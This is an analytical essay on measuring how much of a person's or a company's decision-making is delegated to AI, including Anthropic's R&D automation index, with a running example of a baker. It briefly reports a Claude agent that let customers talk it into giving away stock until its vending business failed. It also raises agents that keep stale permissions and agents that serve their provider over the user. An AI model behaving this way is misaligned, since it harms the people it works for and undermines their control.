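The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that when a scale gives only an order, medians make sense but means strictly don't. He admitted that researchers who ignored this often got useful results anyway, and schools routinely average grades. If everybody agreed to score the autonomy levels from 0 to 5, two bookkeepers who assigned the same levels would get the same average. But agreeing on scores means agreeing on how much worse each level is than the one before it, which a ranking alone can't determine.

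Alternatively, one can pick a level and report the share of tasks at or above it. This sets d in the formula for S to 1 for every decision at or above that level and 0 for the rest.

| Cutoff | X's share | Y's share |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or higher | 100% | 100% |
| Level 2 or higher | 100% | 50% |
| Level 3 or higher | 100% | 50% |
| Level 4 or higher | 0% | 50% |
| Level 5 | 0% | 0% |

These shares are the same whatever scores the levels have. They also explain why the averages disagree. Let s₀, s₁ and so on be the scores, with s₀ = 0, and let Gₖ be the share of tasks at level k or higher. Then

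average = Σ (sₖ − sₖ₋₁) × Gₖ

where the sum runs from level 1 to level 5. The average is a weighted total of the shares in the table, and the weights are the gaps between scores. With even scores, every gap is 1, and X gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With the doubling scores, the gap between levels 3 and 4 is 4, so Y's single task at level 4 counts for much more. If X's share were at least as high as Y's at every cutoff, no scoring that respected the order could put Y ahead. Their shares cross, so the scoring decides.

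A cutoff discards some information. With a cutoff of level 4, Ana could move all her decisions from level 1 to level 3 without changing her share, and then a small change to each would raise it from 0 to 100%. A software company could also keep her share low by designing its agent to stay just under the cutoff. If the cutoff were level 5, the company might only need to add a button for Ana to approve each result.

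### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude performs. The company wants the public to be able to follow how much AI is doing to build its own successors.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the data came from the company's internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Such records are probably more complete for work that people discuss than for routine work that an agent finishes without anyone mentioning it. If so, the index could understate the AI's role.

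Each piece of work receives a grade on Epoch AI's scale. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the difficulties Anthropic acknowledges include the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate work that AI produced, so AI seems to have done at least some of the rating. The raters' hardest task is telling level 3 from level 4, because the difference depends on how closely somebody directed the work, which may not be clear from a message in which an engineer thanks Claude for a finished script.

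In August, Claude was at level 4 ("leads") or higher for 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. It was at level 3 ("collaborates") or higher for more than 90%. None of the work Anthropic measured reached level 5.

| Cutoff | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Level 3 or higher | More than 90% |
| Level 4 or higher | 26% |
| Level 5 | 0% |

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%. It is easy to miss that the 90% includes the 26%. Subtracting the 26% puts more than 64% of the work at exactly level 3.

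The same set of grades can therefore give a headline figure of 0%, 26% or more than 90%. The company would far exceed a 50% limit if "collaborates" counted as delegation, but would be well under it if only "leads" did. The 26% also depends heavily on the raters' judgment, because so much of the work is at level 3. If they had put a tenth of the level 3 work at level 4, the figure would have been about 32%.

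The rise since February also depends on the cutoff. If all the work that reached level 4 had previously been at level 3, the share that Claude leads would have grown by at least 25 percentage points, and the share at "collaborates" or higher would not have grown at all. The average level, scored evenly, would have risen by about 0.25 on a scale of 5. Each share changes only when work crosses its cutoff, so the 26% doesn't show whether the work changed greatly in six months or much of it was already close to level 4.

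Still, the index is more informative than a plain count of decisions. Claude's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to Mint, so a plain count would give Claude a share of nearly 100%. By grading the work, Anthropic can separate the quarter that Claude leads from the much larger part that people still direct closely.

Outsiders may eventually be able to check the grades. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access to internal data and systems, and have them monitor figures like these. Comparing companies is harder. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI uses the same list of research tasks but publishes how often its agents succeed in each category. Success rates describe what the agents can do, and a company with very successful agents could still require approval for every step.

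### Lines of work that AI leads throughout

A single share for a whole company can also hide where the delegated work is. Pistillo and colleagues object that people may remain involved in most of the work on average while AI leads every task in one line of research, which they call a closed loop. AI could keep making effectively automatic improvements within that loop while the company's overall share looked moderate.

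If a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks, AI's share is 26% however those tasks are distributed. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, so that people handle most of each line. Or it might lead all ten tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere, so that no person leads any part of those two lines.

AI-led tasks probably cluster, because an agent that has just designed an experiment is well placed to run it and analyse the results. Closed loops could therefore appear long before the overall share is high. If AI-led tasks were instead scattered at random, closed loops would be rare. With 26% of tasks led by AI, the chance that a line of five tasks would be wholly AI-led is 0.26⁵, or about one in 840.

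Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report a level for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which every task is at level 4 or higher. The flag would add information that no company-wide cutoff could provide. However, a company could remove the flag by defining the line of research more broadly to include one task that a person leads.

Ana's bakery could have a closed loop as well. Suppose her agent forecasts sales, orders the flour, checks the deliveries and pays the mill, all without asking her. If the forecast is too high, the order will be too large, but the delivery will match the order and the payment will match the delivery. Each check will pass, and nobody may notice the error until there is no room left for the flour. If Ana checked only the deliveries herself, her share would hardly change, but she would see the flour pile up.

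## Weighting decisions by importance

A plain count gives Ana's checking of a flour delivery the same weight as her signing of a lease. The formula for S lets each decision have its own weight, w, and it seems right to give the lease more weight than the delivery. Philosophers who study freedom have long argued about whether a measure should include such weights.

### Traffic lights and religion

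In his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, Charles Taylor argued for ranking freedoms by importance. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had outlawed religion but probably had fewer traffic lights for its population. Most believers worship in public about once a week, while red lights stop a city driver several times a day. If one simply counts restricted acts, British traffic lights restrict more than the Albanian ban does, so Albania looks like the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, because people care more about freedoms that serve more important purposes.

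In *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty*, Doyle (2020) replies that Taylor miscounted, because freedom of religion is many freedoms. A state that made everyone live as the Amish do would dictate their clothes, transport, schooling and work at every hour of the day. Doyle also argues that most people would give up church to escape a traffic light that controlled every movement of their bodies and could stay red all day. If Doyle is right, a careful count shows why freedom of religion matters more, without anyone having to rank freedoms by importance.

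A bookkeeper could treat Ana's lease the same way. It fixes her rent, her address and the size of her oven for years, so he might enter it as dozens of decisions. But he would have to choose how many, and choosing 50 entries rather than 500 would implicitly set the lease's weight.

Ian Carter, who proposed measuring actions by place and time, agrees that importance matters but leaves it out of the measure. In an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Costella, 2021), he says that freedom has value beyond that of the particular things it allows. A measure that ranks options by their worth is useful, but it doesn't show how much freedom a person has. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, sets out Carter's reasons. A released prisoner is glad to be free to act, even with no particular action in mind. People also don't know what they will want later, so they have reason to keep options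 they can't yet see a use for.

Ana hasn't lost any options, since she can take back most of what she delegates, but people may also value making choices in general. Madden (1982), in *Perceived control and power in marriage*, cites studies suggesting that people cope better with illness, ageing and bereavement when they control small things, such as the time of their meals, even when they can't control the main problem. A share weighted by importance would give mealtimes almost no weight. Ana still controls the large things, so her letters may mean less to her than mealtimes do to someone in a nursing home, but she still has a reason to keep the plain count next to any weighted one.

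### From 80% to 5.75%

The two figures can be very far apart. The 60 letters in Ana's month involve €600 in total, the 25 supply orders €5,000, the 12 decisions about prices and staff €14,400, and the three large commitments €60,000. That makes €80,000. The AI handles all the letters and 20 of the supply orders, so if each decision's weight is the money at stake,

S = (60 × €10 + 20 × €200) / €80,000 = €4,600 / €80,000 = 5.75%

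By count, S was 80%. For a count to give 5.75% as well, Ana's own 20 decisions would have to unpack into about 1,311.

The money weights also give most decisions little effect on S. The three large commitments have 75% of the total weight, so Ana could delegate the other 97 decisions and S would reach only 25%. If the limit were 80%, she could not reach it as long as she signed one of the three contracts herself. A rule that reserved one large contract for her would have the same effect without any calculation.

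Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka similarly complained that a measure that ranks freedoms by their value adds little to a list of the valuable ones, and Carter partly agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* lists this among the unsolved problems of measuring freedom overall. Matthew Kramer has proposed a compromise that starts with the physical extent of the available actions and then uses multipliers to adjust it for value, which is close to multiplying d by w. Carter objects that the multipliers still depend on the worth of doing particular things, so the result mixes two quantities he wants to keep separate.

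A share-based limit needs to weight decisions by importance, but not too unevenly. Without weights, it counts Ana as having given up her bakery, and with very uneven weights, it in effect covers only three contracts.

### Five ways to weigh a decision

Money is the easiest weight to collect, because the amounts are already in the accounts. But the amount spent can differ greatly from the amount that depends on the choice. Ana pays about €200 for flour, but choosing one mill over another may save her only €10. Money is also the wrong weight when a decision is mostly about people. Dismissing a baker who has worked for her for 15 years might cost €1,200, the same as mispricing cakes.

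The bookkeepers could instead weight each decision by the time Ana would take to make it herself, estimated from the months before she had an agent. Suppose she would take 5 minutes for a letter, 12 for a supply order, 50 for a decision about prices or staff and 400 for a large commitment. The total is 2,400 minutes, and the AI's decisions account for 540 of them.

| Weight | Delegated share |
|---|---|
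| Every decision equal | 80% |
| Time Ana would take | 22.5% |
| Money at stake | 5.75% |

Time at least reflects how much of Ana's thinking the AI has replaced, but people often spend it on whatever they find easy to discuss. C. Northcote Parkinson's satire *Parkinson's Law* describes a committee that approves a nuclear reactor in two and a half minutes and then debates a bicycle shed for 45. If Ana dithers over the colour of her shopfront and renews her insurance in a minute, weighting by time treats the colour as the more important decision.

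A lease differs from a letter partly because it is hard to get out of. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told shareholders that people should deliberate slowly over decisions that are hard to reverse, which he compared to one-way doors, but can make reversible ones quickly. The bookkeepers could weight each decision by the cost of restoring the earlier position within a month. An oven that Ana buys for €20,000 and could resell for €15,000 would get a weight of €5,000, while a €20,000 lease that she could not end early would get the full €20,000. This method works well for contracts but can underweight reversible decisions that nobody revisits. Ana could change her pension contributions for free at any time, so their weight would be zero, even though leaving them unchanged for 30 years might determine how she lives in old age.

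Regret puts the emphasis on what could go wrong. In decision theory, the regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available. If p(s) is the probability that the world turns out in way s, then

expected regret = Σ p(s) × (best payoff in s − payoff of the choice in s)

Suppose the agent picks the more expensive mill one time in ten, overpaying by €30 each time. The expected regret of an order is then 0.1 × €30 = €3. If there is a 20% chance that another shop would have earned Ana €5,000 more than the one she leases, the expected regret of the lease is 0.2 × €5,000 = €1,000. The lease therefore gets the same weight as about 333 orders.

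Weighting decisions by the regret of the actual choice would give less weight to a better AI's decisions, because it makes fewer mistakes. If Ana made some mistakes and the AI made none, her delegated share would be zero, even if the AI ran the whole bakery. The bookkeepers could avoid this by using the regret of a random choice, which doesn't depend on who decides. That would still give no weight to a choice between two equally profitable shops, even if it mattered to Ana that one was next door to her mother.

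A large decision perhaps matters most because it shapes the ones that follow. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of this kind, called empowerment, which is used in research on artificial agents. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different situations an agent can reach in a given number of steps. If Ana could run her shop in 64 different ways before signing the lease and in only eight afterwards, signing it reduces her empowerment by log₂ 64 − log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A flour order barely reduces it, because she can order differently next week.

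But the measure counts situations whether or not anyone cares about them. If Ana throws out eight ribbons, each of which she could have hung in the window or left in the drawer, she loses 2⁸ = 256 possible window displays, or 8 bits, which is more than the measure gives the lease. To exclude the ribbons, someone has to judge which situations matter, but the weight was supposed to supply that judgement. The total can also count part of the oven's importance twice, if the lease gets extra weight for limiting which oven Ana can buy and the oven is also on the list.

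Each of these weights measures something that makes decisions important, but none works for every decision. They also come in different units, so combining euros, minutes and bits would require another set of weights.

### Husbands, wives and eight decisions

Sociologists have been measuring two people's shares of decisions since at least 1960, when Robert Blood and Donald Wolfe published *Husbands and Wives*, a study of marriages in and around Detroit. They asked wives who usually made the final decision in eight areas. Hacker (1977), in *Problems in Defining and Measuring Marital Power Cross-Culturally*, lists them: the husband's job, the car, life insurance, holidays, the house or apartment, whether the wife should work, the doctor, and the weekly food budget.

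Each answer received a score from 1, if the wife always decided, to 5, if the husband always did. The sum of the scores measured the husband's power. This is in effect a version of S with eight units, five values of d and equal weights. A husband who always chose the house therefore raised the total above its midpoint by as much as a wife who always set the food budget lowered it.

Constantina Safilios-Rothschild objected to this in a 1970 review of the research, pointing out that decisions differ in importance and that couples make some far more often than others. Suppose a wife sets a food budget of €100 every week for ten years, and her husband chooses a €200,000 house once in that time. If the two kinds of decision have equal weight, each spouse has half the power. By count, the wife makes 520 of 521 decisions, or 99.8%. By money, she controls €52,000 of €252,000, or 21%.

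Hacker adds that the researchers assumed which problems mattered to American families in general, when they could have asked each couple. For her own research, she planned to ask husbands and wives how strongly they felt about each disagreement and to use the answers as weights. A colleague, Lenora Greenbaum, pointed out that someone who wins a decision she hardly cares about shows more power than someone who wins one she cares about deeply. Strong feelings about a decision could therefore justify a higher weight if the researcher wanted to measure who got what they wanted, or a lower weight if the researcher wanted to measure who was able to prevail.

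Safilios-Rothschild later distinguished two kinds of power in marriage. A spouse with *orchestration power* makes the few important decisions that determine how the family lives, which take little of his time, and can leave the frequent, time-consuming ones to his wife. She has *implementation power*, and may feel powerful because she makes so many decisions, but she makes them within limits he has set.

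Later research fits this distinction fairly well. Madden studied 37 couples and found that wives who did more household tasks felt they had less control over whether they did them. For both sexes, feeling in control of the tasks was associated with a happier marriage, but making more of the final decisions was not. The sample was small, and happier people may just feel more in control. Society Today's *Behind Closed Doors* (2024) describes a study by Jaclyn Wong and Allison Daminger in which women did extra work deciding how to run the household, while both partners treated the man's career goals as shared goals. In *power plays*, Daminger calls one of the couples' strategies "balancing a decision portfolio". A couple who balance their portfolio by counting decisions can consider themselves equals even if the man's job determines where they live.

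An AI assistant mostly receives implementation power. Ana's agent writes letters and orders flour for a business she designed, and the programmers in Anthropic's study also kept most of the planning. Implementation is a burden for an overworked spouse because it takes up her free time. That concern doesn't apply to an AI, so the arrangement that was unfair to wives may suit Ana very well.

The two kinds of power are not always separate, though, as when the agent shortlists the suppliers that Ana sees. Ana could also give away orchestration power without giving away much else. If she took back all her letters and orders and let the AI make only the three large commitments, the share weighted by money would rise from 5.75% to 75%. A limit based on the plain count would still allow the change, because the count would fall from 80% to 3%.

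### Weights that grow when a list gets longer

Suppose Ana sets the weights by judgement, dividing 100 points among her four kinds of decision. Her weights will depend partly on how the list divides her decisions. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt showed in 1988 that people give an objective more total weight when a list splits it into parts, even though the parts cover the same thing. Psychologists call this the *splitting effect*. Detailed questions raised the count of food decisions in a similar way, but here the splitting affects how important the decisions seem.

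A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein shows how much the categories in a list can affect people's estimates of frequency. They gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what proportion of failures each reason caused. One group saw six named causes and a category for all other problems. A second group saw only three of the named causes, so the other three belonged under "all other problems". Based on the first group's answers, that category should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but the second group put it at only 14%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing causes.

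Suppose Ana gives 10 points to correspondence, 20 to supply orders, 30 to prices and staff, and 40 to large commitments. The AI does all the correspondence and four fifths of the ordering, so S is (10 + 16) / 100 = 26%. If the form instead lists letters to customers, suppliers, the landlord and the council separately, she might give each of them 6 points and keep the other weights the same. S becomes (24 + 16) / 114, or 35%. The form's designer could therefore push her over a 30% limit without any change in what she delegates.

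The index of women's empowerment in agriculture reduces this risk by setting weights from the top down. It gives each of five areas 20% of the total, then divides that share among the area's indicators. Resources has three indicators, each worth a fifteenth of the total, while income has one, worth the full 20%. Adding another indicator for resources would reduce the weight of the existing ones and leave the area at 20%. Ana could do the same by fixing the weight of correspondence before anyone divided it up, though whoever chose the areas would still influence the result.

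### A share of decisions and a share of influence

Even with perfect weights, how much a party decides would still differ from how much it affects what happens. This difference is easiest to see in voting. In 1965, the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a voter's power by how often that voter can change the result. In any combination of voters who could pass a proposal, a voter is critical if the proposal would fail if that voter alone switched sides. A voter's *Banzhaf index* is the number of combinations in which that voter is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all voters.

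Suppose Ana, her husband and the AI settle questions about the bakery by weighted voting, with 100 votes in total and 51 needed to win. If Ana has 50 votes, the AI 49 and her husband 1, three combinations can win: Ana and the AI, Ana and her husband, and all three together. Ana is critical in all three, the AI only in the first, and her husband only in the second. The AI and her husband each hold one of the five critical positions, so each has a power index of 1/5, or 20%, even though the AI has 49 votes and he has 1.

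| Ana's votes | AI's votes | Husband's votes | AI's share of votes | AI's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 0 | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 49 | 1 | 49% | 20% |
| 49 | 49 | 2 | 49% | 33% |

The AI has 49% of the votes in every row, but its power ranges from zero to one third. Banzhaf found real cases of members who had votes but no power. On the board that governed Nassau County, New York, in 1964, three of the six members had 25 of the 115 votes between them, but none of the three could ever change the result by changing their vote, however the other members voted.

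S has the same weakness as a share of votes, because it adds up what each party decides and ignores how the decisions combine. If Ana leases a bakery with room for only one small oven, she has largely settled how much flour the agent will order. If the agent writes the sales forecast she uses to set prices, it affects 12 decisions that the ledger attributes to her.

An index like Banzhaf's can't simply replace S, because it needs an exact rule for how separate choices produce a result, which a voting body has but a bakery doesn't. The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely. In the last row of the table, if Ana's husband always voted as the AI advised, he and the AI would together have 51 votes and the AI's choice would win every time, but the AI's index would still be 33%.

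### Who sets the weights

Ana has the best claim to set the weights, since it is her life and she knows what matters in it. She could use questions like those of Wheeler and colleagues, who asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, how much the results of each task affected their own long-term well-being or identity, and how much the task influenced the well-being of people they cared about.

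Ratings like these can capture the 15-year employee, whom weights based on money miss. But if Ana used them directly as weights, a lease could count for at most five letters. If she rated letters 1, supply orders 2, prices and staff 4, and large commitments 5, S would be 100 ÷ 173, or 58%, because there are so many letters that they would still outweigh the contracts. She would need a scale with no upper limit, which people find harder to use consistently.

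The more serious objection is that delegation may change her ratings. A person who hasn't chosen a supplier for two years may come to think that choosing suppliers never mattered. If she then lowers the weight of those decisions, S will fall as she loses interest in her own business. As with the list of decisions, Ana could guard against this by setting the weights before she starts to delegate and keeping the old ones for comparison whenever she revises them.

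The AI could set the weights instead. It sees every decision, doesn't get bored and could estimate what Ana cares about from how long she hesitates or how often she changes a draft. But the company that sells it would have the same conflict of interest as in drawing up the list, and Ana would find it hard to notice a small change to each weight. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents about the general risk that an agent might put its provider's business goals ahead of their own needs. Letting the AI set the weights would also be a large handover, because the weights determine how much every other handover counts. Hacker made a related point about marriage, observing that the real struggle may be over who decides who is to decide.

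An outside body, such as a regulator or a consumer organisation, would be more neutral, but it would have to decide how much a recipe matters compared with a lease for people it has never met. One baker may see recipes as the whole point of her work, while another buys frozen dough and cares only about the location. Cote reports Carter's argument that liberals, who want the state to stay neutral between ideas of a good life, seem barred from ruling on which freedoms are valuable. The same argument applies to an official table of which decisions a person should mind losing.

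The body could let Ana choose the weights and regulate only how she sets them, for example by requiring her to fix the weight of each area first and by keeping the vendor from editing the form. Two bakers who made and delegated the same decisions in a month could then get different results, with one over the limit and the other under it. That would be reasonable if they cared about different things, but the software could not distinguish this from one of them filling in the form to avoid the warnings.

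## Adding up over time and setting the line

Ana's figures so far cover a single month. But a person can take years to hand over most of her decisions, so the bookkeepers also have to decide how to combine the months.

### Three meanings of "cumulative"

A cumulative measure could count the decisions Ana newly hands over in each period, all the decisions AI has made for her so far, or the decisions it currently has authority to make. Suppose she starts with no AI and faces the same 100 decisions every month. She hands over five more each month, and the AI keeps making every decision it has received.

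| Month | Newly handed over | Share of all decisions since the start | Share now outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 5% | 22.5% | 40% |
| 16 | 5% | 42.5% | 80% |

By month 16, the AI has made 680 of the 1,600 decisions since the start, and it has authority over 80 of Ana's 100 recurring decisions. A monthly review of changes would have shown a 5-point increase each time.

New handovers never come near a limit of 50%. The outstanding share reaches it in month 10. If Ana stops at 80%, the share since the start reaches the limit in month 20, four months after she last handed anything over.

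The share since the start also depends on when counting begins. If the bookkeepers included the ten years before Ana had an agent, they would add 12,000 decisions that she made herself, and the share would fall from 42.5% to 5%. This share is also slow to fall when a person stops delegating. If Ana took back everything after month 16, the outstanding share would drop to zero at once, but the share since the start would take another 18 months to fall to 20%.

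That slowness could be useful to someone worried about skill, because it reflects how much practice Ana has missed. New handovers show how fast her delegation is changing. The outstanding share comes closest to measuring the original worry, that a person may find she has handed over most of her decisions without choosing to.

Outstanding authority can also exceed what the AI does in any month. Ana's agent might be allowed to hire a plumber in an emergency, though no pipe has burst yet. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies keep "permission lists" of the actions their AI systems may take with different levels of human approval, including none. A similar list for Ana's agent would include hiring a plumber, but the list alone wouldn't give the share of decisions she has delegated, because each permission takes up one line however often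 the agent uses it.

A count that restarts with each conversation can miss slow growth in delegation. The scoring guide that Sharma and colleagues used for conversations with Claude includes a "moderate" pattern of delegation, in which a user asks what to do and receives specific recommended actions, typically at least three times in one conversation. Someone who asked twice in each of 100 conversations could make 200 such requests without fitting that pattern.

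Slow growth is plausible because people seem to become more comfortable delegating as they do it. *DoubleAgents* (2025) tested an AI system that helps organisers track tasks and assign time slots. Participants' average comfort with letting it do the planning rose from roughly 5 out of 7 to around 6.5. But this may be because the system worked well, and greater comfort doesn't necessarily mean that people hand over more decisions.

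### Renewal, lapse and taking decisions back

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways agents fail their users, describes permissions that stay in force after the original conditions have changed, because nobody has renewed, narrowed or withdrawn them. If Ana lets her agent choose the flour while she is ill and it is still choosing a year after she recovers, a record of new handovers would have no entries after the first week.

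The agent can also change how it uses its authority. The same work describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock, and its purchases included a live fish. The business went broke. Counting the agent's permissions would not have revealed the problem.

One remedy is to make each standing authorisation lapse after a fixed term unless Ana renews it. If she hands over five decisions a month and renews none, the outstanding share levels off at 12 × 5 = 60% with a 12-month term and at 30% with a six-month term. But if she renews half of the 12-month authorisations as they come up, the share still reaches 80%, in month 20 instead of month 16. Fixed terms therefore protect her only if she thinks about the renewals, and people often approve such requests by habit.

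She can also take decisions back before they lapse. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, says that delegation should always be explicit, revocable and open to renegotiation, and that the user should be able to pause a task or change its scope at any time. But a user who is free to take a decision back may not be able to make it well. After two years, Ana may no longer know which mills deliver on time, while a baker who delegated last month could resume ordering tomorrow. Even if both had the same outstanding share, Ana could find hers much harder to reduce.

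### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described the best-known case of small steps leading to a bad end in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference. Each week he may try out various settings before the dial returns to where it was. He can then leave it there or turn it up by one for $10,000, but he can never turn it down.

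At every setting he seems to have a good reason to continue, since he will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and if he accepts every offer, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly return the money to get back to 0. His preferences are circular, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

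Ana's handovers follow a similar pattern if each one saves her some time and leaves her feeling just as much in charge. A number showing how far she has gone would not be enough on its own, because the self-torturer has a numbered dial and still turns it too far.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a variant of the self-torturer who has amnesia. He gets the same offers but forgets each one, so he thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems to act reasonably every time, even though he ends up in the same agony. A person who approves handovers one by one without a tally is a little like the amnesiac. Recording S would make her more like the original self-torturer, who knows how he reached setting 300 and what lies ahead.

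Ana could set a limit in advance by counting her steps, but the count would not show that any one step mattered more than the others, because going from 49% to 50% takes no more away from her than going from 48% to 49%. She is much better off than the self-torturer because she can usually take decisions back, so if she delegates a little too much, she only has the trouble of reversing it.

### Plans, tipping points and comparisons

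One way out of the puzzle is to deny that every step is worth taking. If the 1,000 steps together do more harm than good, and if the harms and benefits simply add up, then at least one step must do more harm than good.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose argument Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, suggest that the self-torturer could detect the added pain by trying the settings many times in different orders and describing the pain each time. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. He would then have evidence that the second setting hurts more, even though he can't feel the difference when he moves between them. Eventually another $10,000 would no longer make up for the extra pain.

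Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a similar puzzle arises when every step is equally harmful. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. No cigarette is worse than the one before, so a smoker who weighs them separately, and whose preferences don't change, should smoke either all of them or none. Yet it seems sensible to smoke a few and then quit.

Delegation could carry risks of this kind. If each of Ana's standing authorisations had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a serious loss, her chance of at least one loss in a year with 45 authorisations would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or 36%. It would be 39% with 50 and 55% with 80. She might find 55% unacceptable, but the 1% risk of the next authorisation would look the same whether she already had 10 or 79.

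Another solution is to pick a stopping point in advance and stick to it. Michael Bratman argues that a self-torturer who abandons his plan should expect to keep going to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason a rational person should expect that. If he planned to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26, he has more money and can't distinguish the pain from what he would have felt at 25.

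White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects to relying on plans for a different reason. A man who never makes a plan and drifts to setting 1,000 has clearly gone wrong somewhere, but he hasn't broken a plan. This matters for Ana because people who drift into delegating most of their decisions probably have no plan to break either.

White proposes that the self-torturer should take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one. This means comparing each setting with where he began and with the settings in between, not just with the previous one. White borrows a method for this from Erik Carlson. The self-torturer considers settings far enough apart to have clear preferences between them, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting in the series but likes 350 less than one of them, he should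 stop at 300.

Ana could use the same method to set her limit. She could describe her month at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, then find the highest share she prefers to all the lower ones. If she prefers 60% to every lower share but finds 80% clearly worse than 40%, her limit is 60%. This seems a better use of S than waiting for the number to look alarming, because it makes her compare whole arrangements.

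The result would still depend on how she spaced the comparisons. If she had considered 5%, 25%, 45%, 65% and 85% instead, she might have chosen 65%. She also has to imagine arrangements she has never tried. White's rule makes an exception for changes that a person could not reasonably have foreseen, so a plan that made sense in January may carry little weight in December if the agent has improved far more than she had reason to expect.

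### Why 50% and not 45%

Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution starts with ordinary projects such as writing a book. The writer has to spend many hours typing, but no particular hour is necessary. If she always did what she most wanted to do at the moment, she would never finish. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is.

In their view, a person with a vague project must do enough for it over time, and may work on it even when something else would be better at that moment. The self-torturer has two vague projects, making money and living fairly free of pain. He may stop at any setting that serves both acceptably, but he isn't required to pick a particular one.

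Running her own bakery is a vague project for Ana too. She can therefore rationally stop handing over decisions at 45% or at 50% without proving that she has found the right number, even though handing over another would always save her some time. But the vagueness gives her no reason to choose 50% over 45%, and it doesn't mean she has made a mistake if she sets a limit of 50% and stops at 51%.

White considers the account incomplete because it doesn't explain when the permission applies. Suppose a nuclear plant near a writer's office is leaking radiation and she could work just as well at home. Staying at the office would serve her vague project, but it would be absurd.

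Economists and philosophers who think people should always choose the option with the highest expected value can give much the same advice. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, treats the puzzle as a version of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing nearly all of them does.

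In Elson's model, each turn of the dial adds the same value in money but more harm from pain than the turn before. The value of the money exceeds the harm by the most at setting 10, so the self-torturer should stop there. Real preferences are less exact, so this peak becomes a zone of settings in which it is indeterminate, or impossible to know, whether he has reached the best one. He should stop somewhere in that zone, and no setting in it is clearly better than the others.

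If 45% and 50% both fall in Ana's zone, either will do. She still has reason to pick one, because otherwise she could put off stopping at 45%, then at 50%, then at 55%, with an equally good excuse each time. She could choose 50% just because half is easier to remember.

A number chosen this way can easily justify a reminder at 50%, but a refusal is harder to defend because it would have been just as sensible for Ana to stop at 51%.

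### Selling "substantially all" of a company

Company law has a similar line. In the US state of Delaware, directors can sell a company's assets without a stockholder vote unless they sell "all or substantially all" of them. The statute doesn't define "substantially all" as a percentage.

In the leading case, *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.*, Judge Quillen (1974) considered a conglomerate's plan to sell its oil business for more than $480 million. Signal had started in oil in 1922 but had since bought other companies, including an aerospace company and Mack Trucks. The oil business made up 26% of its assets, 41% of its net worth and about 15% of its revenues and earnings. An expert for a stockholder who opposed the sale valued the oil properties at $761 million, which would have raised their share of the assets to about 42%, still less than half.

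Quillen also applied a qualitative test. A sale needs a vote if the assets are quantitatively vital to the company's operation, and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. Signal regularly bought and sold businesses by then, so he concluded that it was not selling "substantially all" of its assets.

The opinion discusses an earlier dispute over a loan agreement, in which a company had sold stock that made up 47.4% of its assets by book value. The court used actual value instead and put the share at 75% or more. In a later case, which LexPlug's *Katz v. Bregman* summarises, a steel drum maker wanted to sell a Canadian subsidiary that held over half of its assets and earned all of its profit. The company would have switched to plastic drums. The court applied the test from *Gimbel* and required a vote.

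Courts have not drawn a numerical threshold from these results. LexPlug's *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc. Case Brief* reports that a Delaware court firmly rejected a simple rule such as a majority of asset value. Faegre Drinker's *Is a Stockholder Vote Necessary?* (2022), a law firm's guide updated in July 2025, still says the statute leaves the phrase undefined and judges must interpret it.

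By a similar test, Ana would probably not be handing over her bakery by delegating the 60 letters, whatever their share of her decisions, but she might be if she delegated her recipes, prices and staff. This test is closer to what she cares about than a percentage is. But judges see few of these sales, and lawyers on both sides prepare the evidence. An AI that checks a limit after every handover would have to make the same judgement many times a month, probably with no one to argue against it.

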